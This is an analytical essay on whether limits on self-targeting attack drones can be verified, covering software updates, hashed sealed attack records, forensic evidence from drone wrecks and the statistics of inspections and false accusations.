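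### Why an inspection can be out of date overnight

Inspectors under the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow counted missiles, launchers and bombers. These are large objects that take time to build or convert, so a count stayed roughly accurate for months.

Drones with last-mile guidance are different, because many of them already have the parts that self-targeting needs. An inspector could visit a depot on Monday, examine 200 of its 10,000 drones, and correctly find that every one waits for a pilot to mark a target. On Tuesday, technicians could load an update that sends each drone at the object with the highest recognition score. The drones would look the same, but the inspector's report would now be wrong about all 10,000. Companies already plan updates on this scale, such as Auterion's swarming software for 50,000 drones.

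A treaty could try to avoid this problem by regulating hardware, for example by requiring every attack drone with recognition software to carry a control link. An inspector could check for the link by opening the casing. The V2Us without modems would break such a rule. But Russia could put the modems back and leave them switched off, and the rule would also apply to a drone that recognises landmarks to navigate to stored coordinates.

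A better hardware rule might require a chip that arms the warhead only after receiving a coded command, which the pilot's station would send when the pilot marks a target. The drone could then finish its attack even if jamming cut the link. Bypassing a well-made chip would take more than a software update, but a technician with a soldering iron could probably do it. Armies would also have to let outsiders examine how their weapons detonate.

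### A sealed record of every attack

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favoured a ban, proposed checking attacks instead of weapons, because a weapon under human control can look identical to one that isn't. A state would have to be able to show that a person had decided on each attack.

The scheme begins when a pilot attacks a truck and the control station records what the pilot saw and did, and when. The army keeps this record, which may contain military secrets.

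The army then needs a way to prove that nobody has altered the record, and a cryptographic hash can provide one. A program turns the whole file into a short string of characters, the hash, and changing a single pixel of the video produces a completely different string. With a sound hash function, nobody can work back from the hash to the video or make a second video with the same hash. The army can therefore give the hash to an international body without revealing the video's contents. If it does so soon after the attack, it can't later edit the record without detection.

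In the last step, after an allegation, inspectors ask for the record of an attack at a given time and place. The army opens the record, and the inspectors recalculate its hash. If the two hashes match, they can check whether the record shows that a person marked the truck before the drone dived at it.

Data storage would not be a serious obstacle. A common type of hash is 32 bytes, so the hashes for Ukraine's roughly 1.6 million strikes a year would take about 51 megabytes. Storing 20 megabytes of video for each strike would take 32 terabytes a year, which fits on a few hard drives.

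The scheme also avoids a likely objection. Turkey, where the Kargu-2 comes from, told the expert group in September that nothing in the group's report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. A recording of the pilot's screen and commands contains neither. If the Kargu-2 crews in Libya had kept such records, and their side had been willing to share them, the UN Panel could have quickly settled a question that specialists argued about for years.

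A matching hash proves only that the record has not changed since the army sealed it. An army could seal a staged recording, in which an operator clicks on a truck that the software has already chosen. It could also seal no record at all. A missing record may mean that the army is hiding a violation, but it may equally mean that a shell destroyed the control station.

Random checks would help with some of this. If a share *v* of the recorded attacks broke the rule and inspectors opened *n* records at random, their chance of finding at least one violation would be

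1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the records contain violations, inspectors who open 300 have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If 0.1 percent do, the chance falls to 26 percent. These figures hold only if the army seals honest records of its own violations, and it has a strong incentive not to. Inspectors would also need an independent count of attacks to notice missing records.

### What is left when the drone explodes

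Sealed records suit a large drone that flies home with its recorder. A small attack drone destroys its recorder along with the target, and a tamper-proof recorder would add to the price of a weapon that may cost only a few hundred dollars. Most of the evidence would have to come from the control station, and how much the station could record depends on its link to the drone.

| Type of attack | What the control station can record | Can the record show who or what chose the target? |
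|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers by radio or cable until impact | Everything until the explosion | Yes |
| A pilot marks a truck, then jamming cuts the link | The mark and the last pictures | Yes, but not whether the drone hit that truck |
| The link fails and the drone starts to search by itself | The last pictures, with no mark | Not by itself; a hand-steered drone that was jammed and crashed would leave the same record |
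| The drone never has a link | Only the mission file loaded before launch | Often, if the file is complete and genuine |

The last row covers the V2Us without modems and the Molniyas around Zaporizhzhia. An army could adapt the scheme to them by sealing the mission file before launch. A drone whose file contains a route and one set of coordinates works much like a cruise missile. If the file instead contains a search area 5 kilometres across, the class "truck" and an instruction to dive at the first match, the drone is self-targeting, and inspectors can establish that without a flight log.

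An army could seal one file and load another. The other side can help check for this because it collects some drones that fail to explode. If specialists copy the mission file from a captured drone and its hash matches one that the launching army sealed before the attack, the file must be genuine, since the captors could not have invented a file to fit an existing hash. If no hash matches, the launching army may have sealed a false file or the captors may have altered the memory, and inspectors would need other evidence to tell which.

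A match would have been valuable in the Zaporizhzhia case, where the most important evidence was code that only Ukrainian specialists had read. It would have removed the suspicion that somebody changed the memory after recovery, although people could still disagree about what the code did.

The larger obstacle is that both armies would have to cooperate with an outside body while fighting each other. Even the hashes would reveal how many drones an army launched and roughly when. An army could avoid this by sending the hashes in delayed batches, but the delay would give it time to alter the records.

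### Does a rule need an inspector?

The spread of last-mile guidance strongly supports the view that a ban cannot be verified, and it is a convincing objection to banning the self-targeting capability itself. The main definitions of autonomous weapons exclude such guidance, so as it spreads, most attack drones will legally carry the camera, the processor and perhaps the recognition software that self-targeting needs. An army could then obey a ban completely and still be able to break it with its whole fleet after one update. Its opponent would know this and keep an update ready too. Cheating would bring the most advantage under heavy jamming, when outsiders can see least, and more frequent inspections would not remove that temptation.

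The objection is weaker against limits on use. Much of the law of war has no inspectors. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, has no inspection system, and lasers designed to blind soldiers have not become a normal weapon. Rules of this kind work mainly by changing what armed forces buy, how they train and which orders their lawyers will approve. Ukraine may offer an example. Kokhanovskyy said government restrictions had stopped his "Terminator" project, and no foreign inspector was involved.

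Such a rule can be fragile. By the summer of 2026, Ukrainian officials were discussing how to relax theirs. Armies also probably lost less by giving up blinding lasers than they would by giving up drones that can attack under jamming.

Compliance with a rule on use is easier to check if the rule sets limits that leave traces. The ICRC recommends banning autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people directly, and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks but not houses that soldiers are using. An investigator who recovers a mission file can compare its attack rules with limits like these, and with a maximum search area or flight time if the instrument sets one. A list of the object classes a drone can recognise would not be enough, because the drone may need to recognise people in order to avoid them. If the instrument required only "appropriate"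 human control and let each state decide what that meant, the investigator would have no limit to compare the file with.

The case for forensic evidence is that a campaign of hundreds of illegal attacks leaves duds behind, even though a single attack is easy to hide. If, for illustration, one self-targeting attack in 200 left a readable computer in enemy hands, the enemy would have a 92 percent chance of getting at least one over 500 attacks. If encryption and self-destruct circuits cut the rate to one in 2,000, the chance would fall to 22 percent.

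That second figure is a reason for caution about 2026. The builders of the Molniyas reportedly left the drones' memory unencrypted. An army can easily correct that mistake once the press has reported it, so investigators may find less in future wrecks. Encryption can't hide a missing antenna or a flight without radio signals, but those clues are equally consistent with a drone flying to stored coordinates.

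Probably nobody can verify that *m*, the share of attacks in which software chooses the target, is exactly zero. Showing that an army's *m* is several percent looks feasible if enough drone wrecks reach people who can analyze them. That evidence would expose the largest violations of a rule on using the software. It would help much less in checking compliance with a ban on possessing it, since an army could keep the software off its drones until it wanted to use it.

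### When a click counts as human control

All these schemes depend on identifying when a person chose the target. In June 2025, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of SIPRI questioned how much that moment matters. They compared autonomous weapons with software that recommends targets to a person, whose approval may be only nominal. SIPRI has also noted that the draft definition then under discussion would not cover such software, which Israel reportedly used in Gaza. The adopted wording is looser about which components belong to a weapon system, but a strike that a person approves would still seem to fall outside it, because approval is a form of intervention.

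Two systems with an operator "in the loop" may have very different error rates, as a made-up example shows. Software proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. A hurried operator catches two of the mistakes and approves everything else, so 8 of the 98 approved targets are wrong, or about 8 percent. A careful operator catches eight, which leaves 2 wrong out of 92, or about 2 percent. With no operator, 10 percent would be wrong, so the hurried operator's error rate is much closer to the rate with no operator than to the careful operator's.

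Sealed records could help here too, because they would show how long each operator looked at a target and what was on the screen. The share of proposals that operators reject is harder to interpret, since even careful operators would reject few proposals from very accurate software. A more direct test would be to disconnect the weapon, slip known false targets into the queue, and count how many the operators catch. Airports similarly test baggage screeners with artificial images of weapons.

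CSIS's proposal to include command software in the definition addresses a related gap. For example, a reconnaissance drone might film a road while a program on a distant server picks out a truck and sends its position to a second drone, which flies there and explodes. Investigators who took apart the second drone would find only navigation equipment, so it would look no more autonomous than a cruise missile, even though no person chose the truck. Any count based on wreckage would miss the attack because the server that chose the target would not be among the debris.

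EJIL: Talk! warns that, under the wider definition, equipment that is not a weapon might need legal review as part of one merely because it could feed information into an autonomous attack. An army's maps and ordinary surveillance cameras could end up in the same category as a Harpy. It seems more useful to record, for each attack, who or what chose the object to attack and what information that choice was based on. This would cover the server without classifying every camera as a weapon.

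American rules may also change. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09, a deadline that passed in September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has published a revised directive. If the new text covers command software or changes the definition of semi-autonomous weapons, the number of American weapons counted as autonomous could jump even if the arsenal stays the same. Anyone comparing figures from before and after the revision would first have to classify the same weapons under both versions.

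### What a wrong estimate costs

Overstating how common self-targeting is can make it seem too late to limit it. If every army seems to rely on such weapons already, governments can argue that none will give them up, and some will start programmes to match enemy drones that in fact have pilots. Readers could conclude that a limit is too late from the Lieber Institute's description of human approval as "effectively dead". Activists in Geneva were more careful. They said that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely rolled out, according to ABC News. Their account is also a better argument for acting soon, because states can more easily agree to limit a weapon before their armies depend on it.

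Understating how autonomous weapons are can leave some that armies already use outside the rule. If diplomats believe that real autonomy is still years away, they may write a definition that covers machines that plan their own missions but excludes a cheap drone that dives at the first truck-shaped object. Paragraph 25 avoids that mistake, but the finished instrument could still omit weapons already in stock. The technology also changes quickly. The V2U lost its modem and gained a new kind of modem within about eight months, so drafters who rely on a description from 2026 may be regulating a drone that is no longer flown by 2028.

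Once a limit is in force, mistakes about single attacks become damaging too. Suppose one attack in 100 breaks the rule, and a forensic clue turns up in 90 percent of illegal attacks and 5 percent of legal ones. Out of 10,000 attacks, the clue would appear in 90 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 lawful attacks, so about 85 percent of accusations based on it would be false. An accused government could fairly publicise those errors, and few people would then believe the accusations that were true.

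If a second clue of the same quality were also required, and the two clues were independent, they would together point to 81 violations and about 25 lawful attacks. The share of accusations that are right would rise to roughly three in four, but the number of missed violations would rise from 10 to 19.
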